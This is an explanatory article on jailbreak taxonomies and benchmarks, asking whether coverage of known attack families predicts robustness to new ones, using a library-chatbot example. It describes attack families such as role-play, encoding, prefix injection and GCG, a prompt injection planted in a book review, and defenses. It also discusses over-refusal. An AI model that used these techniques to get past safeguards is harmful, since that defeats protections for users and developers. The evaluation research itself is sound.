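# Does covering known jailbreak categories predict robustness to new kinds of attack?

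## Jailbreaks, defenses and three meanings of "unseen"

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most research on jailbreaks concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, and users keep finding ways to disguise those requests so that the model answers anyway. Since about 2023, researchers have named dozens of these techniques, sorted them into categories and used the categories to build benchmarks, or standard test sets. A developer can now report how a model did against each category, such as role-play attacks or attacks in code. Attackers are not limited to these categories, so much of the value of such a report depends on how well it predicts resistance to techniques that nobody has listed yet.

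Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels but must never give away the ending. When a reader asks outright who the murderer is, the chatbot politely refuses. When another reader claims to be the novel's copy editor checking the last chapter, the chatbot gives the name, so that reader's message is a jailbreak.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the definition as a formula in *SoK*, a survey of the field. P is the forbidden request, and T is the attacker's way of rewriting it. The model M receives T(P) and returns a response R = M(T(P)). A judge, either a person or another model, compares R with P to decide whether R fulfills P. The judge does not look at T(P), because the rewriting may have made the request unrecognizable. In the library example, the judge checks whether the reply names the murderer, whatever story came with the question.

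Prompt injection is a related problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a jailbreak by who works against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. For example, a novelist might hide a line in an online book review telling any chatbot that reads it to recommend only his own novels. A reader who then asks the chatbot for a suggestion gets bad advice. Many defenses apply to both, and some studies test both together.

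### Where a defense can sit

The library can protect its endings in several ways. In safety training, the developer collects requests for endings, some of them disguised, pairs them with refusals, and adjusts the model's parameters until it gives those refusals. Added instructions are a fixed text placed before every conversation, and they don't change the parameters. A detector is a separate classifier that reads the incoming message, the outgoing reply or both, and blocks what it flags.

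The fourth kind of defense works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers, or change them to make the model more likely to refuse. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), for example, selects a few attention heads (the components that carry information from one part of a text to another) and rescales them. Xu and colleagues count five kinds of defense instead of four, mainly because they separate input filters from output filters.

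### Scoring attacks, and scoring refusals

The usual measure is attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden output, as scored by a judge. Suppose testers send 100 attacks and 100 ordinary questions to each of three versions of the library's chatbot.

| Version | Attacks that reveal an ending | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 40 | 1 |
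| With a detector | 5 | 4 |
| Refuses every message | 0 | 100 |

The version that refuses everything scores best when only attacks are counted. It also scores best on the defense success rate that Xu and colleagues define, the relative fall in attack success: (40 − 5)/40 = 87.5% for the detector and (40 − 0)/40 = 100% for total refusal. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) write in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." MLCommons is a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and this one compares each system's answers to plain harmful requests with its answers to the same requests in disguise. Across eight downloadable models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones, but three of the eight gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests. Those three may be truly robust, the judge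 may have made errors, or the models may reject anything that resembles a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

Only the last column of the table shows which version is useless. A false positive occurs when a detector flags a harmless message, and over-refusal, also called false refusal, occurs when a model refuses a harmless request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes over-refusal to overly cautious safety training, in particular to the stock refusal phrases in the training examples. At a rate of four refusals per 100 harmless requests, a library that receives 10,000 ordinary questions a month would turn away 400 of them.

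Measured over-refusal also depends on which harmless questions are used. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) measures it on seven standard benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words. In the library example, an XSTest question would be "Which novel did Dickens leave without an ending?" *AttentionSwitch* reports an average attack rejection rate of 96.58%, a benign pass rate of 97.68% and an over-refusal rate of 10.08%. Without the last figure, the defense would seem to have almost no effect on harmless requests.

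Judges also make mistakes, which complicates measuring robustness to new attacks. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four automated judges on the same 596 human-labelled responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were not harmful. The other three judges, all general chat models, caught between 6% and 65%. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked judges against 6,642 human labels and found that their performance often fell to near chance when the attack, model or topic changed.

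*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how a judge's errors affect the measured success rate of an attack. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. If the true rate against the library's detector is 5%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the expected measured rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.25%. About half of that comes from failures counted as successes. A new kind of attack can change the style of a model's responses, which can change the judge's error rates. So when a defense seems to do worse or better against a new attack, part of the difference may come from the judge's errors.

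The number of tries matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the attack success rate usually counts goals met, and many studies count a goal as met if any of several tries works. With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries give at least one success 98% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an extreme case in which testers repeatedly sent harmful requests without disguising them. Their success rate was 100% according to a check that looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% according to a stricter judge.

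### What the attacker wants and how the attacker asks

The word "category" can refer to a hazard category or an attack family. A hazard category is the kind of harm a request is meant to produce. An attack family is a group of techniques that a taxonomy treats as working in the same way. For the library, giving away endings is one hazard, and disclosing what other readers have borrowed would be another. A reader can try the same technique, such as posing as someone with a right to know, for either purpose.

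Maple and colleagues treat the two dimensions as independent, and cross eleven hazard categories with attacks from a taxonomy based on mechanism. A test set can cover every hazard on such a list with plain requests and contain no jailbreaks. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) presents a detector, FrameShield, that does about as well on goals missing from its calibration data as on goals included in it. This is evidence that the detector generalizes to new goals, but it doesn't show how well the detector would work against new methods of attack.

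Even when the hazard stays the same, "unseen attack" has three meanings in the literature, which differ in how much the test differs from what the defense's developer worked with. An attack method is one specific technique for producing jailbreaks, usually with a name and a paper, and a family contains several methods. Posing as the copy editor and getting the chatbot to speak the detective's lines in a stage version are two methods in the role-play family.

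- A new prompt from a known method: the developer trained the detector on copy-editor messages about forty novels, and the tester sends one about a forty-first.
- A new method in a known family: the developer trained on copy-editor messages, and the tester tries the stage play.
- A new family: the developer trained on role-play of every sort, and the tester asks for the murderer's name in a number code.

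Results for a new prompt and for a new method can differ a good deal. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave defenses one example of each of six attack strategies, generated many imitations of each example, and let the defenses adapt. The best defense, a retrained detector, cut attack success by 99.6% on new prompts from the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions, which might, for instance, hide the request in a different code. The share of attacks that survived was therefore about sixteen times as large for the altered versions. These differed only slightly from the examples, so they fall somewhere between a new prompt and a new method.

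Whether attacks count as separate families or as methods within one family depends on the taxonomy. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. It includes a held-out-family test, which uses attack families that the developers left out when they trained or tuned the defense. The detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average, with no false positives. However, each of the four "families" is a single published method, and all four pursue the same goal. The result shows that detection carried over between methods, but it would be no evidence about new families under a taxonomy that put all four in one family.

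### Coverage as training and coverage as measurement

Coverage is the share of a taxonomy's attack families that a test set or training set includes. It could help against a new family in two ways, and one can work without the other.

One way is through training. Nasr and colleagues say many defenses assume that training on varied attacks will carry over to attacks the model was not trained on. If the developer of the library's chatbot trains it against role-play, codes and slow questioning over many turns, it should then also hold up better against a trick that is none of these. The other way is through measurement. The library tests five vendors' chatbots on the listed families, buys the one with the lowest attack success rate, and hopes that it will also do best against a new trick.

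Suppose all five vendors train on the list. They may all become more robust in general and score close to zero, in which case the training has worked but the library can no longer use the scores to decide which to buy. If training instead repairs only the listed weaknesses, it does nothing against the new trick, yet the scores could still correctly rank vendors who never trained on the list. Using the same attacks for training and testing tends to spoil the measurement, which is one reason Maple and colleagues keep their benchmark's attack set secret.

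A defense can also resist new attack families with hardly any training coverage. In one experiment, *AttentionSwitch* trained a defense only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. Its average attack rejection rate was 96.44%, compared with 96.58% for a version also trained on human-written jailbreak templates and machine-optimized strings. A strong result on a new family therefore does not show that coverage produced it. Testing that requires comparing wide coverage with narrow coverage.

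Let a(D, f) be the success rate of attack family f against defense D, and let g be a family missing from the list. Coverage in training helps if adding listed families to D's training lowers a(D, g). Coverage in testing helps if defenses with low a(D, f) on the listed families also tend to have low a(D, g). The testing relationship would be enough for the library, which only has to choose between vendors. A developer deciding whether to release a model with dangerous knowledge also needs some idea of how high a(D, g) could be.

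### The average attack and the best attack

People commonly use either the average or the maximum to turn a table of a(D, f) for many families into an overall verdict. The average describes what happens if attackers pick a technique from the list more or less at random, while the maximum describes an attacker who tries several and keeps whichever works best.

A model's average attack success rate can be very different from the success rate of the best single attack against it. Xu and colleagues ran thirteen attack methods against ten models, all of them now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same average attack success rate, at 23.2% and 23.6%. The best single method against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReNeLLM, succeeded 79.5% of the time, while the best against Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPTFuzzer, succeeded 64% of the time. GPTFuzzer succeeded only 1% of the time against Claude 3.7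 Sonnet, so a tester who used only that method would have thought the model almost immune.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes the same problem for a detector. Under an attack based on genetic search, which breeds new prompts from earlier ones, the detector let through 3% of attempts and looked like the safeguard most worth keeping. Under a second family of attacks, written by a language model, it let through 19.3%, even though that attack had a median of only 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the genetic search. The order was reversed for a safeguard that worked by adding instructions, which let through 75% under genetic search and 7% under the second family.

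The gap also appears within a single method. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried 36 settings of one encoding method on 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B, a small open model. The average setting succeeded 15.9% of the time and the best one 81%, but every request got through under at least one setting. An attacker with time to try all 36 therefore faces, in effect, no defense. A universal jailbreak is even more dangerous, because a single technique defeats a system's safeguards across most or all forbidden requests in a domain. In the library example, one message would open the ending of every novel.

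All of these figures describe attacks that already existed. A static test uses attacks that were fixed before the defense was built or chosen without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. Nasr and colleagues re-tested published defenses with adaptive attacks, and they argue that worst-case robustness should be judged against the strongest adaptive attacker. Adding a family of attacks to a static test can raise or lower the average attack success rate, but it cannot lower the maximum. The highest success rate in the test is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker can achieve. To treat it as an upper bound as well, we would need a reason to think that the untested families are no more effective than the tested ones.

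## How jailbreak taxonomies are built

A taxonomy of jailbreaks sorts attacks into groups and usually divides those groups further to form a tree. When a tester reports results for every known attack family, the list of families comes from a taxonomy. Published taxonomies range in size from two categories to a tree with 507 end points. Some researchers sort attacks by the weakness they exploit in the model, some by the wording of the prompt, and others by how the attacker produced the prompt, so two attacks can be close together in one taxonomy and far apart in another.

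### Sorting by weakness, wording or construction

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed one of the simplest schemes, with two categories, each explaining why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where developers train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and the attacker finds a request for which the model puts helpfulness first. The second is mismatched generalization, where the model learned an ability from its original training text that the safety training never covered, so it understands requests it hasn't learned to refuse. A reader who persuades the library's chatbot to name the murderer for a school lesson is exploiting competing objectives. If the chatbot answers a question written in a number code because all its refusal examples were in plain English, the cause is mismatched generalization.

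*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) starts from the same two causes and defines them by regions of training data. The largest region is the text used in pretraining, when a model learns to predict what comes next. Developers then use preference data to teach the model which responses people want. The preference data covers only part of the pretraining region and contains helpful responses, harmful responses and some that are both.

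Competing-objectives attacks exploit the overlap between the helpful and harmful regions. Mismatched-generalization attacks exploit pretraining text that the preference data doesn't reach. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, which occurs in parts of the harmful region where the developer supplied too few examples. Small changes to a prompt there can get past the refusal. Their fourth category, mixed attacks, covers attacks that exploit at least two of these weaknesses.

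This scheme offers an explanation of why attacks work, which a forecaster would want to know. However, an attack's category depends on the target model's training data. If the library's developer adds a few number-code examples to the safety training, the number-code attack arguably moves from mismatched generalization to lack of robustness, even though the attack itself is unchanged. Developers rarely publish their preference data, so anyone sorting attacks this way often has to guess the category.

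The scheme also does little to identify what remains untested. According to Peláez-González and colleagues, no preference dataset can feasibly cover everything in pretraining, so some regions will always be uncovered. An attack from any of these regions belongs to a listed category, however little it resembles the attacks testers have tried.

Rao and colleagues sort attacks by the level of language at which the attacker works. Orthographic techniques change the spelling, lexical techniques add particular words or phrases, and at a higher level an attacker can invent a situation, such as a role for the model to play. An advantage is that people can sort attacks from the prompt alone, without knowing anything about the model.

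Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, group attacks by how the prompts are made, separating those people write by hand from those an algorithm finds. They sorted 17 attack methods into six categories and ran them on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions from 16 hazard categories. They also tested the attacks against eight defenses. Heuristic-based attacks, which search for a working prompt automatically, could achieve high success rates, but defenses stopped them easily, so their success rate against undefended models was a poor predictor of the danger they posed to defended ones. Sorting attacks this way helps to estimate how much effort they take, but a person and an algorithm could arrive at the same prompt, and a defense that receives only the prompt could not identify which category it came from.

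### Seven families and a student challenge

Most of these schemes come from reading the literature. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) combined the literature with attacks they collected themselves. They gave 48 students from a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B-instruct, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included eliciting gender bias and getting the model to reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and succeeded in 185 of them. The researchers labelled each conversation with all the techniques it contained, using a taxonomy of seven families that they refined as they labelled.

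| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Builds up misleading or harmful context | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Assigns a role or sets up a story | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses argument, emotion or pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a complex task | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets another goal against the safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
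| Privilege escalation | Pretends to have special access | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Distorts the surface of the request | 139 | 9.4% |

Students who asked without using any technique succeeded in 6.4% of 110 conversations. The highest success rate, 23.5% of 51 conversations, was for "automatic attacks", a label outside the seven families. These attacks used trigger strings that earlier researchers had found by optimization. The taxonomy puts such strings under encoding and obfuscation, but the researchers labelled them separately in the data. If no conversation carried both labels, adding the 51 conversations to the encoding and obfuscation family would raise its success rate from 9.4% to 13.2% and move it from seventh place to fourth. The ranking also depends on which tasks students used each family for, because nearly half of the attempts to get around an arbitrary restriction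 succeeded.

Family averages also hide large differences between techniques. Prefix injection, which makes the model treat planted text as part of its own conversation, belongs to the goal-conflict family. Conversations that combined it with other techniques succeeded 31.1% of the time, versus 11.9% for the family as a whole.

Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether the taxonomy helps a model recognize attacks. They gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks, with and without the taxonomy. GPT-5 recognized 60 (65.9%) without it and 71 (78.0%) with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attacks it had missed and missed 2 it had caught, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, all 91 conversations were attacks, so the result doesn't show how many harmless conversations GPT-5 would have flagged. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy on the same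 challenge, so the experiment provides little evidence about techniques from outside the collection.

In a second experiment, GPT-5 had to name the techniques that had worked. On average, it found 26% of the correct families with the taxonomy and 22% without it. It was much better at noticing an attack than at identifying its type. This is mildly encouraging for new families, because it suggests that a detector may not need the right category to notice an attack.

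### The MLCommons method

MLCommons had a practical reason to want a stable taxonomy, because results from different versions of its jailbreak benchmark were hard to compare. Attacks lowered the share of safe responses from text models by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and by 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller drop as evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions.

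The method for choosing attacks appeared between those releases, in February 2026. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, begin with six requirements for a taxonomy that a benchmark can use:

1. It covers only attacks that consist of a single prompt to a finished model.
2. It sorts attacks by mechanism, meaning how the prompt gets past the safeguards, rather than by the harm that results.
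3. Every prompt belongs to exactly one leaf, or end point of the tree.
4. Each branching point uses a single rule to separate its branches.
5. Every category contains prompts that testers can actually run.
6. The tree spans the major families of attack.

Each requirement is meant to prevent a particular problem. If a prompt could belong to two leaves, for instance, testers might count it twice and overstate their coverage. The paper compares eight earlier taxonomies, including one from the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, against the requirements and finds that none met more than three. The domain-based taxonomy met one. The requirements were written for benchmarks, and many of the earlier taxonomies had other purposes, so missing some requirements doesn't make the earlier work bad.

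The authors then collected reusable types of attack, such as a template that works repeatedly, rather than individual prompts. Their procedure was similar to the one medical researchers use to select trials for a review. The authors fixed their search terms in advance, searched four academic databases for work from 2015 to 2025, removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full. They also searched public lists on GitHub, because some important jailbreaks circulated there before any paper described them. A source had to be in English and give enough detail for the authors to place the attack in the tree. A separate rule lets in attacks that suddenly become prominent, for example through press coverage or vendor warnings. This procedure finds only attacks that somebody has made public, so it misses working techniques that attackers keep secret.

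The authors then drafted a tree from existing knowledge, before sorting the collection. It has four main branches:

- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request and keeps its meaning. A reader might misspell "murderer" when asking the library's chatbot for the name.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code, unusual characters or a rigid format. The number code belongs here.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or take on a role, such as the detective in a stage version.
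- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt fit together. A reader might ask for a long reading-group handout and put the question about the murderer in the middle.

After that, the authors worked from the bottom up. They placed each collected attack in the leaf that matched its main mechanism. They flagged attacks that fit two leaves or none, and leaves that had become too broad to mean much. They first tried to fix these problems by tightening definitions, and split or merged branches only when that failed. After every change, they reclassified the whole collection. The finished tree has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves.

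Even seventeen leaves allow an enormous number of different prompts, so the taxonomy ranks mechanisms in three tiers. The benchmark reports results for tier 1, while tiers 2 and 3 are for wider research. Version 1.0 uses twelve attacks, with at least one in each of the eight categories. Each attack belongs to only one leaf, so at least five of the seventeen leaves go untested even though every category is covered.

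The taxonomy excludes attacks across languages, tampering with training, flaws in the surrounding software, instructions planted in documents, and schemes that mainly deceive people. It also excludes attacks that unfold over several turns, because these depend on the state of the conversation and on an attacker who adapts, which makes them hard to label and repeat.

That is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, but it removes some effective attacks. In the student challenge, the most successful of the seven families was data poisoning, which includes gradually building up a harmful request over many turns. (MLCommons uses "data poisoning" to mean tampering with training data.) The benchmark also excludes single prompts that combine several techniques when none is clearly dominant. Most of the students' conversations had more than one label, and the most effective pair of techniques succeeded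 in 6 of 20 conversations.

### When to stop refining

A taxonomist could keep splitting branches indefinitely, so the February paper includes rules for when to stop. After a full round of sorting, Maple and colleagues check whether the tree needs a new branch, a split or a merger, and whether two branches describe the same mechanism. They also check that every leaf has at least one real attack and that every collected attack fits exactly one leaf. If the tree passes, they judge whether it is small enough to use, clear to practitioners and broad enough for current attacks. They stop refining the tree when another round changes nothing.

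The rule establishes that the tree has a place for every attack in the collection, but not whether it has a place for attacks outside it. Suppose the library's staff collect 60 messages that got the chatbot to reveal an ending. They sort the messages into 12 types, find that each fits exactly one type, and stop. The next week, a reader gets an ending by uploading a photograph of a handwritten question, which none of the 12 types covers, even though the staff followed the rule correctly.

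Two other parts of the method make the rule easier to satisfy. The method excludes prompts with no dominant mechanism and sources that describe an attack too vaguely to place it, which removes some of the hardest cases before the check that everything fits. The tree also can't include a leaf for a mechanism that nobody has found yet, because every leaf must contain a real attack. An empty leaf would record that someone expects such an attack but hasn't tested it.

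Better evidence would come from freezing the tree on a certain date and counting how many later attacks need a new leaf. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, requires only the existing collection. It puts the chance that the next item is of an unseen type at n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of types with exactly one example and N is the number of items. If six of the library's 12 types contain a single message, the estimate is 6/60, or 10%. But this assumes that the next attack comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Someone who has read the list and deliberately avoids everything on it would violate that assumption, and such people are the main concern here.

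The taxonomy comes with a procedure for handling an attack that fits no existing branch. Researchers first describe exactly what is new about the attack, then propose a branch and look for other attacks that use the same trick. Next they add the branch provisionally and re-sort the whole collection. They keep it only if it explains something the old tree didn't and still classifies attacks by how the prompt is manipulated. Otherwise they remove it or merge it into an existing branch. One of the paper's examples is an attack that exploits the limit on how much text a model can process, which might justify a new top-level branch.

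An attack unlike any known one could therefore end up in an existing branch. The upper levels are also meant to keep their meaning from one release to the next so that results stay comparable, and new mechanisms are preferably added as leaves. This makes sense for tracking progress, but a benchmark could report that it covers all four families both before and after someone invents a very different attack.

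### One method in three taxonomies

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses optimization to find a string that makes a model more likely to comply. If a developer trains a detector on requests in ciphers and similar encodings and then tests it on GCG, the developer's choice of taxonomy determines whether this is a held-out-family test.

| Taxonomy | Encoded requests | GCG | GCG would count as |
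|---|---|---|---|
| Seven families from the challenge | Encoding and obfuscation | Encoding and obfuscation | A new method in a known family |
| Four-branch tree of February 2026 | Encoding abuse | Perturbation | A new family |
| Regions of training data | Mismatched generalization | Lack of robustness | A new family |

Giarrusso and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues under encoding and obfuscation. The other placements of GCG follow from the definitions in the two schemes. The detector's score would be the same in all three rows, but a developer using either of the last two could describe that score as evidence of resistance to a new family. The boundaries within a single scheme can also be fine. In the four-branch tree, an automated search for a reusable string counts as perturbation, while one that rearranges the parts of a prompt counts as composition and ordering.

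A developer who says that a defense generalizes to unseen attack families should therefore name the taxonomy that defines those families. The claim would be even more convincing if the test attacks were new under several taxonomies, because the result would depend less on how one group of researchers defined its categories.

### Judge reliability by attack family

The February paper contains no robustness scores. The researchers had tried attacks from across the tree, but they decided not to publish the results because they hadn't analyzed the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack. They therefore couldn't tell whether a surprising result came from the model or from a blind spot in the judge. In its announcement of the method, MLCommons (2026) recommends checking judges family by family, since overall figures "can mask systematic blind spots." MLCommons had already listed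 its judge's error rates, "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions," among the limitations in a description of version 0.5.

Suppose role-play and number codes each succeed against the library's chatbot 10% of the time. The judge never counts a failed attack as a success, but it catches 90% of the successes when the chatbot replies in plain English and only 30% when it replies in code. The measured success rates are then 9% for role-play and 3% for codes, and the library would wrongly conclude that codes are a third as dangerous as role-play.

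MLCommons published scores in October 2026, with version 1.0. Maple and colleagues report that, on responses labelled by people, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's own responses. If it had flagged 37.9% of the safe ones there too, the measured unsafe rate would have been at least about 37.9%, even if every response were safe, but the measured rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge's error rate therefore depends heavily on which responses it is judging. The labelled set also contained no examples of two of the benchmark's attacks. The judge couldn't properly handle the attack chosen for content framing and deception, so that category has no published result.

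Among the categories with results, role-play and templates had the highest unsafe-response rate, at 35.7%. Wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format, were next at 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct overrides and both perturbation categories fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. The gap of about 20 points between the top two categories and these four may well be real, but the differences among the four are small enough that errors by the judge could explain them. Maple and colleagues suggest that encoding tricks may have had a low rate because some models couldn't decode the prompts. If so, a more capable model could give more unsafe responses to the same attacks, unless its safety training covers encoded requests.

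## How much of the known attack space benchmarks cover, and what that says about the rest

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, May 2026), a large audit from Palo Alto Networks, checks how much of a taxonomy of attacks the public benchmarks test. The company sells security products, so it has some interest in finding gaps. The researchers began with 932 papers on attacks against language models, dating from early 2023 to April 2026. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro read the papers and listed 6,366 mentions of attacks, including attacks that a paper only cited. Merging different names for the same attack left 2,521 attack groups, and the researchers designed a tree with 507 leaves to hold them. Gemini did 95.2% of the sorting, and simple name matching did the rest.

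The collection has no attacks for 106 of the leaves. The researchers added these leaves for attacks they thought plausible or knew from elsewhere, such as an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation. The MLCommons method doesn't allow empty leaves, but here they show which kinds of attack the collection lacks.

The researchers also arranged the leaves in a grid, with four rows for what the attacker wants and six columns for the layer of defense the attack gets past. They then checked which cells three benchmarks test. HarmBench covers jailbreaks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover prompt injection against agents (models that can use tools). The table gives the number of leaves in each cell.

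| Attacker's aim | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio, video | Planted text | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | 78 (partly tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (partly tested) | 0 | 13 |
| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

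The three benchmarks together cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%), or four (17%) excluding the two partly tested cells. Three more benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) add no new cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, although Iyer and colleagues say that no two of the main benchmarks overlap. One of those two shared cells contains no leaves, so the grid shows a gap in the literature where two benchmarks already have tests.

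### What counts as covered

If we count leaves instead of cells, coverage rises from 25% to about 80%, because the benchmarks test the most heavily studied cells. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since a cell may have few leaves only because few people have studied it. Counting cells makes sense for a company securing a whole product, which has to prevent excessive computing bills as well as forbidden answers.

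For jailbreaks, however, only the top row matters. HarmBench's four cells contain 364 of the 377 leaves in that row, or 97%. The other 13 involve model internals, which usually require access that users of a hosted chatbot don't have. Most of the gap behind the 25% figure therefore concerns other kinds of attack.

On the other hand, the audit's standard for covering a cell is generous. Five attack methods are enough for full coverage, and HarmBench has five for persuasion, a cell with 108 leaves. It has ten for obfuscation, a cell with 125 leaves, and all ten use automated search to find their prompts. A question written in a number code would belong in the same cell, but none of the ten methods resembles it. Even if all 15 methods belonged to different leaves, they would cover only 15 of the 233 leaves in these two cells that count as fully covered, or about 6%, so a developer could report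 either 97% or 6% coverage for much the same tests.

Academic researchers have also criticized uneven coverage. In *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models*, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) write that most resources over-represent early single-message exploits and neglect attacks that target individual tokens (the units of text a model processes), target written reasoning or use images. They and the Palo Alto Networks team agree that coverage is uneven but differ somewhat on which attacks are neglected, since HarmBench's largest group of methods consists mainly of token-level attacks.

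One comparison in the audit shows why an untested cell could matter. On AdvBench's harmful requests, GCG, which several benchmarks include, succeeded 69% of the time in published work. An attack from the untested model-internals column, which suppresses refusal words as the model generates its answer, succeeded 96% of the time. Iyer and colleagues chose this example to make their case, so it isn't a typical difference, but it shows that untested families aren't always weaker than tested ones.

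### How reliable the sorting is

Human experts checked 200 of Gemini's classifications and judged 92.0% correct (95% confidence interval 87.4% to 95.0%). Only two of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong top-level category. Agreement was lower on finer distinctions. Two experts who independently sorted 115 attacks chose the same cell for 86.1% of them and the same leaf for 70.4%. When Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the same 200 attacks, it agreed with Gemini on the cell for 80.5% and on the leaf for 63.0%. The benchmark audit depends less on these judgments because the researchers matched benchmarks to cells by reading the documentation themselves.

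In 13 papers that an expert read by hand, all 76 attacks Gemini had listed were real, but it had missed nine others. All nine were lesser-known, and some were described in the same paragraph and at the same length as famous attacks it had found. This is a serious weakness if the goal is to learn about unfamiliar attacks.

The way attacks are named and grouped can also distort coverage counts. GCG appears under 29 names across 376 papers, so a careless count could treat one method as 29. Conversely, 60 catch-all leaves each contain at least ten distinct techniques, and the largest holds 126 attacks that alter images. A benchmark that tests only one of those attacks could be counted as covering the whole leaf.

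### Three measures of novelty

Iyer and colleagues report a novelty rate of about 18% and take it to mean that about one-fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy. But they calculated the rate by dividing the 1,173 mentions in which a paper presented an attack as its own by all 6,366 mentions. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with four old ones has a novelty rate of 20%, regardless of how original the new attack is. The rate therefore depends partly on how many comparisons researchers run.

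Counting each attack group once gives a much higher figure of 45%, because 1,133 of the 2,521 groups were still classed as novel after review. Counting only attacks that need a new category gives a much lower figure, because the researchers reviewed the 161 groups that matched no leaf and concluded that none was a new type of attack without a place in the tree. This offers limited reassurance, since they built the tree around this collection and told Gemini to pick the closest leaf unless none captured the mechanism.

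The audit doesn't include the frozen-tree test described in the previous section, but it has a slightly similar check. An independent survey cited 26 relevant attack papers, and although 18 of them were missing from the collection, every technique in those 18 was already in the tree. However, the techniques had been added from other papers that cited them, and a survey cites attacks that people already know about.

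The novelty rate fell from 26.9% in the second half of 2023 to 14.7% in the second half of 2024, then rose to 20.4% in the first half of 2026, so the trend doesn't suggest that researchers are running out of ideas. Gemini's trouble with unfamiliar attacks may have lowered all of these figures.

### Estimating the chance of a new family

The Good–Turing estimate from the previous section, n₁/N, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of items seen. It estimates the chance that the next item is of a new type, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) calls the missing mass.

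Suppose a tester collects 100 attacks, and six of them are each the only member of their family. The estimated chance that the next attack from the same source belongs to a new family is then 6/100, or 6%. If the tester set aside each attack in turn and compared it with the other 99, its family would be missing from them in exactly six cases, so 6% of the attacks would have looked new.

Let pᵢ be the chance that the next attack belongs to family i. The chance that none of the N earlier attacks came from family i is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ over all families. The expected value of n₁/N is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. The two sums differ by at most 1/N, which is one percentage point for 100 attacks.

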